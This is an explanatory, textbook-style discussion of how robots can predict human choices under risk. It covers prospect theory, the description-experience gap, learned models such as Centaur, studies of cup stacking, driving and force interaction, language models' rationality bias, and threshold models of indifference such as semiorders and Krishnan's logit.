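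In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa chose between the same kinds of gambles, presented in one of two forms. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click drew an outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people answered each problem in each form.

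One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% took the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts for people who overweight a rare loss. Of those who learned by clicking, only 28% did. The results for all six problems were:

| Option with the higher expected reward | Other option | Chose the first option after reading | Chose the first option after sampling |
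|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 at 80% | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4 at 20% | Win 3 at 25% | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 32 at 10% | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 4 at 80% | 28% | 56% |
| Win 32 at 10% | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 at 2.5% | Win 3 at 25% | 64% | 12% |

Every difference was in the direction expected if experience makes people underweight rare events, although the one in the second problem was not statistically significant. In the first problem, the rare event is winning nothing, so underweighting it makes the gamble more attractive. Psychologists call the contrast between choices from description and choices from experience the description-experience gap.

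Much of this effect probably comes from small samples. The median student clicked 15 times, about seven times per button. When an outcome has a probability of 10%, almost half of the people who draw seven times will never see it (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). With 20 draws, the outcome should appear twice on average, but 39% of people will see it once or never, while 32% will see it more than twice. So a small sample can be more likely to understate a rare event's frequency than to overstate it.

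The students' choices depended heavily on what they had seen. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32, 12 students saw the loss less often than its true rate implied, and all 12 chose the risky button. Of the 13 who saw the loss at least as often as that rate implied, six chose it.

Prospect theory might still explain this if people overweight rare events as usual but apply the weights to the frequencies they have observed. Someone who has seen no losses would then give a loss no weight. The 13 students had a risk-taking rate of 46%, not far from the 36% among students who read the probabilities, but they are too few to settle the question. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe this explanation but argue that sampling error does not account for all of the underweighting.

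Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may underweight rare events even after many draws because they rely on recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare event. They split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the later half predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

Experience can also outweigh a description of the odds in people's choices. When people repeatedly choose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and see the results, they tend to choose the sure loss at first but switch to the gamble within about five trials.

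For a robot that fumbles 5% of its handovers, the two ways of learning therefore lead to opposite errors. According to the 1992 curve for losses, a new user who reads the 5% figure in a manual will treat it as about 11%. Among users who learn only by working with the robot, about 60% will see no fumble in their first ten handovers and may not prepare for one. No single weighting curve applied to the true 5% can describe both groups. The robot can predict users better by recording which failures each user has seen, and how recently, and using those records instead of its own failure rate.

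### Models learned from large sets of choices

Prospect theory makes restrictive assumptions about how people evaluate gambles, and researchers can test those assumptions with enough data. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did so in a 2021 *Science* article using choices13k, a dataset of people's choices on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to learn the value and weighting curves from these choices instead of specifying formulas for the curves in advance.

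When a network was constrained to follow prospect theory's structure, it learned curves much like the familiar ones. But networks predicted choices better when they let a gamble's value depend on the alternative, whereas prospect theory gives a gamble the same value whatever the person compares it with. Peterson and colleagues then built a model that mixes two value curves with two weighting curves, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. It came close to the accuracy of the least restricted network, and researchers can still plot and interpret its curves. The more flexible networks needed training on many thousands of choices before they overtook the simpler theories.

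Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, went further. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to predict the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments transcribed into text. The data contained more than 10 million choices, many of them in tasks that prospect theory does not address, such as memory tests.

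Binz and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. For people whose data Centaur had not seen, its average score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models designed for the particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57% for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialized model in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared the two.

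The comparison with prospect theory is less fair than these numbers suggest. According to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the prospect theory model replaced the curved weighting function with a straight line:

w(p) = a + bp

A straight line can overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, but raising a chance from 90% to 100% adds no more weight than raising it from 30% to 40%. The model also weighted each outcome separately, which reintroduced the flaw that cumulative prospect theory was developed to fix. If a probability p has weight a + bp, two 10% chances have a combined weight of 2a + 0.2b, while one 20% chance has a weight of a + 0.2b.

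Centaur also had each participant's earlier answers as input when predicting the next one, whereas the prospect theory model used a single set of parameters for everyone. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice in choices13k independently, it only matched the specialized model. This suggests that much of the gain came from information about the individual, which a robot could also use to fit prospect theory's parameters to each person.

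Critics object to the claim that a model like Centaur explains human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms by which people reach their choices. A theory of cognition also rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, for example, but a network trained on data with that pattern would presumably learn it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly notes that, in a task that tests whether people plan ahead, Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning and repeating what worked before but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

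A robot that only has to predict people could accept these limits if the predictions held up in its own setting. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests what such predictions depend on by comparing models on complete transcripts and on versions with the instructions removed or the content masked, including for risky choices. Its models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while Centaur has about 70 billion and would be hard to run on a robot's own computer. Binz and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, but it generalized less reliably to unfamiliar experiments.

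Inferring rewards is harder with Centaur than with prospect theory. Prospect theory separates what a person wants from how they weigh risk, so a robot can use it to update its belief about the reward weights ω. Centaur gives the probability of a choice without separating the two. A robot might describe each candidate set of weights to Centaur in words, but it would then depend on Centaur to interpret the description as the person would.

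A learned model can still help researchers improve a simpler one. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Their first simple model assumed that people counted the positive ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur, the learned model, predicted well and the simple model did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies reduced the simple model's error score, which includes a penalty for extra parameters, from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

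## Robots that predict people facing risk

To predict someone's choices with prospect theory, a robot needs the reward and probability of each outcome, a reference point and a value for every parameter. Kwon and colleagues supplied these for four tasks: a survey about a yellow light, a survey about stacking cups, a study of people stacking cups with a real robot arm, and a pair of maze games. In each task they compared prospect theory with the noisily rational model, using the same amount of data for both.

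Their version uses the 1992 formulas with zero as the reference point, followed by the exponential choice rule. Its only difference from the original is that it rescales each option's decision weights to add up to 1, which changes only options that mix gains and losses. With the 1992 parameters, a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100 have weights of 0.793 and 0.111. Rescaling raises these to 0.877 and 0.123, which multiplies the option's value by about 1.1. Rescaling can't make a positive value negative, but it can change which of two options has the higher value.

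### The yellow light

The first survey asked 30 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was 5% in some questions and 95% in others.

Kwon and colleagues also varied how people learned the odds. Some questions left out the probability, some stated it, and some described what had happened to earlier drivers (of 380 cars that had accelerated, 19 met a red light). People answered each question once with an eight-second limit and once without.

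Accelerating costs $25 on average at 5% and $475 at 95%. It had the higher expected reward in the first case and stopping did in the second, so the late fine must have been between those amounts. Most people stopped in every version. Both models fitted about equally well on the 95% questions, but prospect theory fitted much better on the 5% questions, where the noisily rational model could not predict more than a 50% chance of stopping.

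The measure of fit was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the true share p of people choosing an option with the predicted share q:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The measure is zero for a perfect prediction and grows with the gap between the predicted and actual shares. Kwon and colleagues report its logarithm, so lower scores are better. Across all the driving questions, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model averaged −3.3. If the logarithms are natural and the predicted share is 50%, these scores correspond to errors of about 4 and 14 percentage points.

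The fitted prospect theory model explained the stopping by inflating both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. With the 1992 parameters instead, the prediction depends on the size of the late fine. Both options are losses, so loss aversion cancels out. A 5% chance has a weight of 0.111, and the theory predicts that people will accept a late fine of up to about $41 to avoid the risk of the ticket. It predicts the stopping if the fine was between $25 and $41, but not if it was higher.

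Expected utility can also explain the choice to stop, without prospect theory. It can describe people who pay more for insurance than their average loss, using a utility curve on which large losses are disproportionately bad. Respondents may also have considered consequences that the question left out. An experienced driver asked only about fines may still think about a crash.

In separate questions where one option was far better on average, people chose it 93% of the time. So the correction matters mainly when the expected rewards are close. The person then loses little by choosing the worse option, but a robot that predicts the wrong choice may still collide with them.

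In the opening example of *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, the danger is a driver who runs the light, but the drivers in the survey were more cautious than expected reward implies. A car that wrongly expected them to accelerate would only have waited for no reason. To cover the dangerous case, Kwon and colleagues simulated drivers who accelerated despite a 95% chance of a red light. Only prospect theory could match a majority who did so, but this follows from the formulas and is not evidence about how many real drivers behave that way.

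### Two towers of cups

The second survey had 50 respondents: 14 Stanford affiliates and 36 people from Mechanical Turk. They imagined building a tower of cups with a robot arm and chose between two designs. A stable tower took more effort, never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable tower was quicker to build and earned 105 points, but it collapsed 80% of the time. Respondents learned the points from the instructions and the risk from videos. The stable tower stood in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower stood in one of five.

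The unstable tower's expected reward is 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, one more than the stable tower's. Yet a large majority chose the stable tower, even though it took more work. The noisily rational model scored −1.3. A forecast of even odds would get about this score if roughly 85% of people chose the stable tower, again assuming natural logarithms. Prospect theory scored −8.7, a nearly perfect match.

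One might conclude that the 1992 theory predicts what people did. It doesn't. With the median parameters from 1992, the two towers have these values:

- stable tower: 20^0.88 = 14.0
- unstable tower: 0.261 × 105^0.88 = 0.261 × 60.1 = 15.7

The theory predicts that most people will gamble on the unstable tower, because a 20% chance counts for 26% in their decision. If they weighted the chance at 20% but still had a curved value function, the unstable tower would be worth 0.2 × 60.1 = 12.0, and they would choose the stable one.

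Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters instead of copying them, so their model could still match the majority. If γ stays at 0.61, the stable tower wins only when

20^α > 0.261 × 105^α

which means that α has to be below about 0.81. With no probability weighting at all, any α below about 0.97 is enough. A very slight curve in the utility of points therefore explains the majority choice, and expected utility allows such a curve. The cup survey shows that people depart from expected reward. It does not show that they depart from expected utility.

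The 1992 parameters could also fit people's choices if the reference point were different. Since anyone could have 20 points for certain, some respondents may have treated 20 as the starting level. The unstable tower would then offer a 20% chance of gaining 85 points and an 80% chance of losing 20. Its value would be about −8, compared with zero for the stable tower, mostly because of loss aversion. The theory can therefore predict either choice, depending on the reference point. The formulas don't specify that point, and a robot designer has no obvious way to choose it before seeing what people do.

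### What the survey scores measure

In both surveys, Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. The noisily rational model has only κ, while prospect theory adds curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. For the cups, the models had to match one number, the share of people who chose the stable tower. The choice involved only gains, so prospect theory had three parameters (α, γ and κ) to match that number. Given that most people chose the stable tower, the noisily rational model was bound to fit worse.

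The fitted curves for the yellow light differ between the 5% and 95% questions, so Kwon and colleagues seem to have fitted separate parameters to each. Under prospect theory, however, a single pair of curves should describe a person's choices at both probabilities. Fitting one set of parameters to all the questions would have tested this.

The significance tests are also easy to misread, because their cases appear to be sets of parameters drawn by the fitting algorithm rather than the 50 respondents. The paper reports t(239) = −11.5 for all the driving questions, t(119) = −17.3 for those with a 5% chance of a red light, and t(29) = −13.1 for the cup survey. In a paired test, the number in brackets is one less than the number of cases, so it would be 49 if the cases were people. The 29 matches the 30 sets of parameters drawn, and the 239 matches 30 draws for each of eight conditions.

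Drawing more parameter sets takes little computation and will shrink the p-values. The tests therefore measure how consistently the algorithm found parameters that fit, not whether another 50 people would make similar choices. Still, the majority for the stable tower was probably not due to chance. If the 85% figure is about right, the probability of such a majority among 50 people choosing by coin toss is below one in 100,000.

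### Stacking cups with the robot

In the third study, the robot acted on its predictions. Ten people from the Stanford community, six of whom had worked with the robot before, built the towers with a Fetch robot, which has a seven-joint arm. They first did ten practice trials each to learn how often the unstable tower collapsed. They then built one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used prospect theory, in an order that varied between participants.

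The instructions encouraged people to earn as many points as possible, but in 75% of trials they built the stable tower. The noisily rational robot predicted the unstable tower and reached for the cup that would start it. The person often wanted the same cup, so the robot had to stop and plan a new movement. The other robot predicted the stable tower and picked up a cup that helped to build it.

People finished sooner with the prospect theory robot (t(9) = 2.89), and its hand travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). Here the 9 degrees of freedom do match the ten people. Dividing each t by the square root of ten gives an average saving of about 0.9 standard deviations for time and 0.7 for distance, where the standard deviation measures how much the savings varied between people. Kwon and colleagues report both results as significant at the 5% level, but the distance result is borderline,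 with a two-sided p-value of about 0.052. They treat distance as an indicator of safety because the robot travelled farther when it got in someone's way.

In a questionnaire, people rated working with the prospect theory robot as more efficient than working with the noisily rational robot. They also tended to prefer it as a partner, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on the remaining scales. One participant complained that the noisily rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

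The study gives reasonable evidence that a robot works better with people when it correctly predicts which cup they will take. It gives less evidence about why the prediction was correct. A robot with a fixed rule to expect the stable tower would presumably have done just as well, and so would one that used expected utility with a slightly curved utility function. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would have had to change the points and probabilities between trials so that the models sometimes made different predictions about the stable tower.

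### Unlikely rewards in a maze

The appendix to *When Humans Aren't Optimal* describes a smaller experiment that tests prospect theory more directly. Seventeen people each played two maze games. Each game had two grids with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see both grids but didn't know which one they were on. There was a 95% chance it was the first and a 5% chance it was the second. They had two minutes to pick a route to one of two goals, with just enough moves to get there.

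Rewards along a route add up, so a person's choice at a junction depends on the rewards beyond it. The researchers therefore computed the total reward that a player could still collect from each square and applied both models to these totals. They fitted each player's parameters on one game and used them to predict the same player's moves in the other. Extra parameters don't automatically help in this test, because a model that fits chance patterns in the first game will do worse in the second. Prospect theory predicted the moves better on average, and the difference was significant at the 5% level.

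At one junction in the mazes, players could take 2 points for certain or a 5% chance of 25 points. Of the 17 players, 12 took the gamble, although its expected reward is only 1.25 points. Prospect theory predicts this choice because, with its 1992 parameters, the gamble has a value of 2.24 and the sure 2 points have a value of 1.84.

At the other junction, one route gave players 0.9 points for certain and a 5% chance of another 0.1. The second gave them 1.6 points, with a 5% chance of losing 10. The second route is better on average, by about 1.1 points to 0.9, but fifteen players took the first. With the 1992 parameters, the first route has a value of 0.92 and the second has a value below zero. Even without loss aversion (λ = 1), the second route would be worth only about 0.5, because a 5% chance of a loss has a weight of 11%.

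At least 10 of the 17 players must have made both choices. A person whose utility function flattens out everywhere would refuse the first gamble, and a person with one that steepens everywhere would accept the second. Expected utility theory can still produce both choices, but it needs a utility function that steepens for gains and also treats losses as especially bad. Prospect theory produces both choices, as part of the fourfold pattern, with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published 28 years earlier.

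The mazes are therefore better evidence for prospect theory than the cups, though the evidence is still limited. The players had a median age of 23, and only one game was used to fit the model and one to test its predictions. The time limit made it hard to calculate the best route, so some players may have headed for the largest number they could see.

### Merging into a roundabout

Kwon and colleagues asked people what they would do at a traffic light. A year earlier, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, had applied prospect theory to recordings of real drivers. The recordings came from a roundabout entrance without a stop sign, where an arriving car can merge in front of one already circulating or wait for it to pass. An arriving driver who tries to merge has to brake and give up if the other car doesn't yield.

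The model has three stages. It first learns how much drivers value speed, smooth movement and distance from the other car, using stretches of driving in which they had no decision to make. It then estimates the probability that the other car will yield from how soon each car would reach the point where their paths cross. Finally, it fits α and γ to the drivers' decisions to merge or wait. (The published formula attaches the weight for yielding to the outcome in which the other car does not yield, perhaps through a slip in the notation.)

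On 67 pairs of cars, Sun and colleagues compared this model with a simple rule based on the two arrival times and with a neural network:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Arrival-time rule | 81.82% |
| Prospect theory | 95.45% |
| Neural network, tested on unfamiliar pairs of cars | 65% |
| Neural network, tested on new one-second clips from all pairs | 97% |

The researchers cut the recordings into 2,680 one-second clips, but many were nearly identical moments from the same encounter. Shuffling the clips put moments from the same encounter in both the training and test sets, so the network could recognize encounters from its training data. Its accuracy fell by 32 points when the researchers kept each encounter entirely in one set. The prospect theory model needed far less data because most of its structure was fixed in advance.

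The advantage over the arrival-time rule may rest on few cases, because the two percentages match 18 and 21 correct answers out of 22, or 54 and 63 out of 66.

The fitted parameters were α = 0.98 and γ = 0.67, so the value function was almost straight and the weighting curve was close to the 1992 one. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, as people do elsewhere. But the probability in the model is the researchers' estimate of whether the other car will yield, and nobody knows what the drivers believed. If the estimates were too extreme, so that cars given a 5% chance of yielding actually yielded 13% of the time, a driver with accurate beliefs would appear to overweight small probabilities.

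The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, the same model with γ fixed at 1. Without it, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from probability weighting and how much from learning what drivers value. This early study showed that prospect theory can be fitted to recorded traffic, but it did not establish that drivers follow the theory.

### Pushing against a robot

When a person and a robot hold the same object, the person's choices also involve effort. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot experiment on this with ten participants at the University of Melbourne. Each participant had half a second to move a robot's handle to a target 25 cm ahead. The robot either helped by moving towards the target or pushed the handle to the left. A screen showed the probability of a push, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%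 or 90% and stayed the same within each block of trials.

Before each movement, participants could relax and rely on the robot, or press to the right in case it pushed. Pressing was tiring because the researchers set the robot's push to 80% of the largest force each participant could comfortably hold for three seconds.

Half of the participants pressed almost all the time, whatever the probability. The other half pressed more often as a push became more likely. Lin and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each person. It gives a success a value of 1 and a failure a value of −1, and pressing has an effort cost C. The probability weights come from a more flexible version of Prelec's curve:

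w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^η)

The extra parameter b raises or lowers the whole curve, and values below 1 raise it. The fitted parameters were:

| Parameter | Five who nearly always pressed | Five who adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost, C | 0.01 for all five | 1.14 to 1.55 |
| Curvature of the weights, η | 0.50 to 2.72 | 0.50 to 2.12 |
| Height of the weights, b | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 1.17 |
| Rationality coefficient, κ | 2.15 to 18.78 | 1.76 to 9.21 |

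The groups differ only in effort cost, C. The lowest values the researchers allowed were 0.01 for C and 0.50 for b and η. They describe the first group as strongly risk-averse, but the fitted costs suggest a simpler explanation, that its members hardly mind the effort. If a push has probability p, relaxing is worth 1 − 2p on average and pressing is worth 1 − C, so pressing is better whenever p is above C/2. At a cost of 0.01, that threshold is 0.5%, so even someone with no aversion to risk should always press.

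The experiment can't distinguish a person who hardly minds effort from one who especially hates failing, because the choice depends only on the effort cost relative to the gap between success and failure. One participant's explanation fits both: "I only care about succeeding; the extra effort is not a concern." Another said they trusted themselves more than the robot, a factor the model leaves out.

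The second group pressed in fewer than 10% of trials when a push was 10% likely, and more than half of them pressed in over 90% of trials when it was 90% likely. Lin and colleagues interpret this as underestimating small probabilities and overestimating large ones. They call the result broadly consistent with prospect theory, but the theory's standard weighting curve overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

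The pressing frequencies do not measure perceived probability. With an effort cost of 1.3, a person who understood the odds perfectly and made no errors would never press when the chance was below 65% and always press when it was above. One participant's fitted curve gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.40, four times its true size, but the model predicts that they will press only about 1% of the time at those odds, because the effort outweighs even the exaggerated risk.

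The formula that Lin and colleagues use for the choice also contains a hidden assumption. It states the advantage of pressing as

−C + 2w(p)

This is correct only if the weights for a push and for no push add up to 1, which they generally don't with Prelec's curve. For one participant in the second group, the fitted curve gives two 50% chances a weight of 0.67 each, or 1.33 together. This makes the fitted parameters hard to interpret as prospect theory parameters, even apart from the small sample.

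Lin and colleagues are cautious about the weighting curve. The fitted values of η and b changed a lot with the starting values of the fitting procedure, and an ordinary logistic regression with two parameters described the data about as well as prospect theory with four. They also note that some participants said they had based their decisions on previous trials. The order of the trials may have encouraged this, since the probability only rose or only fell within each round.

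The effort cost is probably the most useful part of these results for a robot that shares a load with someone, because it differed by a factor of more than 100 between the groups, while the weighting parameters overlapped. The robot could roughly estimate it by watching whether the person braces when a push is unlikely.

### Asking a language model

A robot that already uses a language model to understand instructions could also use it to predict what a person will do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested such predictions from 2024 models on 9,831 pairs of gambles from the choices13k dataset. They asked each model which gamble a person would choose and compared its answers with the share of people who chose each gamble.

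When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions followed expected reward much more closely than people's choices did. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected reward, compared with only 0.48 for people's choices. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61, and the best model by this measure, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64. Weaker models were less biased towards expected reward, but they weren't generally better at predicting people's choices.

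Answering without step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias but created other errors. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers in this condition looked like a mixture of two rules, one that used the stated probabilities and one that ignored them. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices than when they asked it to predict people.

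In the cup task, a model that reasons this way would probably calculate that 21 points is more than 20 and predict the unstable tower, the same mistake the noisily rational robot made. It could also be more confident in that mistake, because it would predict a single tower, while the noisily rational model moves towards even odds when its predictions fail.

Predictions that treat people as rational may look right to a robot's designer even when they are wrong about the user. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves. In another earlier experiment, people watched someone choose between bundles of sweets and judged how much that person wanted a particular sweet. They reasoned almost exactly as if the chooser were rational. When Liu and colleagues gave the models the same task, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation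 of 0.97 with the human judges' rankings.

More recent models show a similar tendency in their own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always chose in line with expected reward, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models were less consistent, and the order of the options strongly affected their choices. No leading model's choices closely matched people's, and the highest correlation was 0.42.

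Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Their gambles were variations on only three pairs, chosen to show where people depart from expected reward. They also measured the models' own choices, and a model can in principle choose one way while correctly predicting that people will choose another. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, the models gave similar answers whether they were predicting a person's choices or playing the part of a person.

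Training a language model on human choices, as with Centaur, corrects much of this bias in familiar tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters can predict new participants as well as a reproduction of the much larger Centaur. The trained models also used the content of each question, since hiding the details of the options and outcomes removed about three quarters of what they had learned.

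The advantage shrank when both the participants and the experiments were new. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 trained models predicted people better than the best untrained one, a general model with 14 billion parameters. Larger models did clearly better than small ones. Stacking cups with a robot arm or bracing against its push would also be an unfamiliar experiment, so a designer would need to test the model on choices people make in the robot's own task. The designer could then compare it with prospect theory on the same data.

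## The threshold of indifference

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person faces 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, up to five cubes in the last. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between any cup and the next, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

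Standard choice theory cannot describe this person, because it assumes that indifference is transitive. Someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must also be indifferent between x and z. Applied from cup to cup, this rule implies that the first cup is exactly as good as the last. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, names the economist Armstrong, writing in 1939, as one of the first to argue that indifference is not always transitive.

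Some theories of choice give each option a number and treat people as indifferent only when two numbers are equal. *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (Jamison and Lau, 1973) notes that this assumes people have a virtually perfect ability to tell options apart.

The coffee drinker's indifference has nothing to do with risk, because the drinker knows exactly what is in each cup and faces no gains, losses or probabilities. Even someone who weighs probabilities perfectly can be unable to taste a single grain of sugar. Prospect theory doesn't explain this indifference either, since it also gives each option a single value and lets any difference between two values, however small, affect the choice.

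### Semiorders

Luce's solution was to let people prefer one option to another only when the difference is large enough to notice. In its simplest form, a person with utility function u and threshold δ prefers x to y if

u(x) > u(y) + δ

and is indifferent if neither option beats the other by more than δ. Suppose each extra hundredth of a cube lowers utility by 0.01, and δ is 0.5. The person is then indifferent between one cube and one and a half, and between one and a half and two. The difference between one cube and two is 1, which exceeds the threshold, so they prefer one cube to two.

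Preferences of this kind form a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later reduced the definition to three conditions, which Suzuki lists:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If a person prefers w to x and y to z, they also prefer w to z or y to x.
- If a person prefers w to x and x to y, then for any other option z, they prefer w to z or z to y.

The second condition holds because whichever of w and y has the higher utility is noticeably better than both x and z. The third holds because w must beat y by more than 2δ, so no option can be within δ of both. Scott and Suppes also proved the converse, that if someone's preferences over a finite set of options meet the three conditions, some utility function with a constant threshold describes them.

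Preference is transitive in a semiorder. If x is noticeably better than y, and y is noticeably better than z, then x is noticeably better than z. Indifference is not transitive, so changes too small to notice can add up to one that a person would have refused. A host who added slightly more sugar to each cup could bring the coffee drinker to five cubes without a complaint. A car that drove a tenth of a mile per hour faster each day could reach a speed that its passenger would have refused on the first day.

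According to Weber's law, from 1834, the smallest increase in sugar that people can taste is proportional to the amount already in the cup. If people need 10% more sugar to taste a difference, they notice a tenth of a cube added to one cube but need four tenths added to four. In Luce's original version, the threshold could likewise depend on the level of utility.

In 1959, three years after the coffee example, Luce published the axiom that leads to the noisily rational model. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) describes the 1956 theory as one of limited discrimination and the 1959 theory as one of error-prone discrimination. The 1956 theory doesn't specify what people choose when they notice no difference, while the 1959 theory gives even a terrible option some chance of being chosen. Horan combines the two theories in a rule where a person first discards every option that is noticeably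 worse than another, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their utilities. This rule prevents gross errors, but it still predicts that people are slightly more likely to choose the better of two options that they supposedly can't tell apart.

### Krishnan's model

Four decades earlier, K. S. Krishnan of General Motors had combined a threshold with noise in another way. *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models* (Krishnan, 1977) added a minimum perceivable difference, δ, to the two-option logit model. A person chooses an option only if its perceived advantage exceeds δ, and otherwise considers the two options about equal.

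The probabilities follow from McFadden's version of the logit model, in which the person perceives option a as worth its utility U(a) plus a random Gumbel amount ε(a). Let G be the true gap, U(a) − U(b), and measure utility in units that make κ equal to 1. The person chooses a if

U(a) + ε(a) − U(b) − ε(b) > δ

or, after rearranging, if ε(b) − ε(a) < G − δ. The difference between two independent Gumbel amounts has a logistic distribution, which means that it falls below any number t with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Putting G − δ in place of t gives the probability of choosing a, and the same steps with the options swapped give the probability of choosing b:

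P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − G))

P(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + G))

The rest of the probability goes to "about equal". With A standing for exp(δ − G) and B for exp(δ + G), it is

P(about equal) = 1 − 1/(1 + A) − 1/(1 + B) = (AB − 1) / ((1 + A)(1 + B))

The gap G cancels out of the product AB, which leaves exp(2δ). Since 1/(1 + A) is P(a) and 1/(1 + B) is P(b), the result is

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(a) × P(b)

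With δ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| True gap G | Chooses the better option | Chooses the worse option | "About equal" | Chooses the better option if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

(In the first row the options are equally good, so "better" and "worse" are just labels.)

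The last column is the ordinary logit model. At δ = 0 the factor exp(2δ) − 1 is zero, so nobody answers "about equal", and P(a) becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−G)). A threshold of 1 moves that column down by one row, because people need a gap that is larger by 1 to choose the better option as often as they would with a threshold of 0. When the gap equals δ, they choose the better option half the time.

Krishnan's threshold is softer than Luce's because it applies to the perceived gap, which includes noise. Even when two options are equally good, 54% of people with a threshold of 1 will claim to prefer one of them. When the true gap is 0.5, half the threshold, 38% will choose the better option and 18% the worse one. With enough answers, an observer could therefore still tell which option is better. When the noise is very small compared with δ, the threshold becomes sharp like Luce's, and people always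 choose the better option if the gap exceeds δ and answer "about equal" if it doesn't.

Krishnan tested the model on travellers' choices of how to reach the commuter rail service that runs from Lindenwold, New Jersey, to downtown Philadelphia. It predicted the choices of travellers left out of the fitting significantly better than the ordinary logit model.

A threshold is hard to detect in travel choices because a traveller who sees no difference between two ways of getting to the station still has to take one. The data therefore contain no "about equal" answers, and the analyst has to assume how indifferent people choose. If they choose between the options with equal probability, a threshold of 1 is almost undetectable, since an ordinary logit model with κ lowered from 1 to 0.84 predicts the same choices to within one percentage point at every gap. A threshold of 3 is easier to detect. An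 ordinary model with κ = 0.4 predicts that 69% of people choose the better option at a gap of 2 and 92% at a gap of 6, while the true shares would be 63% and 98%. Krishnan's improvement therefore probably means that the threshold was large or that indifferent travellers did not choose at random but did something else, such as keep to a habit.

### Ties in paired comparisons

Statisticians already had Krishnan's formula. They often use comparisons in pairs to rank things, such as foods in a tasting or teams in a league, and give each item a strength s. The usual version is Luce's 1959 rule, with the strengths as scores, and it leaves no room for ties. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed

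P(a beats b) = s(a) / (s(a) + νs(b))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)s(a)s(b) / ((s(a) + νs(b))(s(b) + νs(a)))

with ν greater than 1. Setting ν = exp(δ) and s = exp(U) turns these into Krishnan's probabilities.

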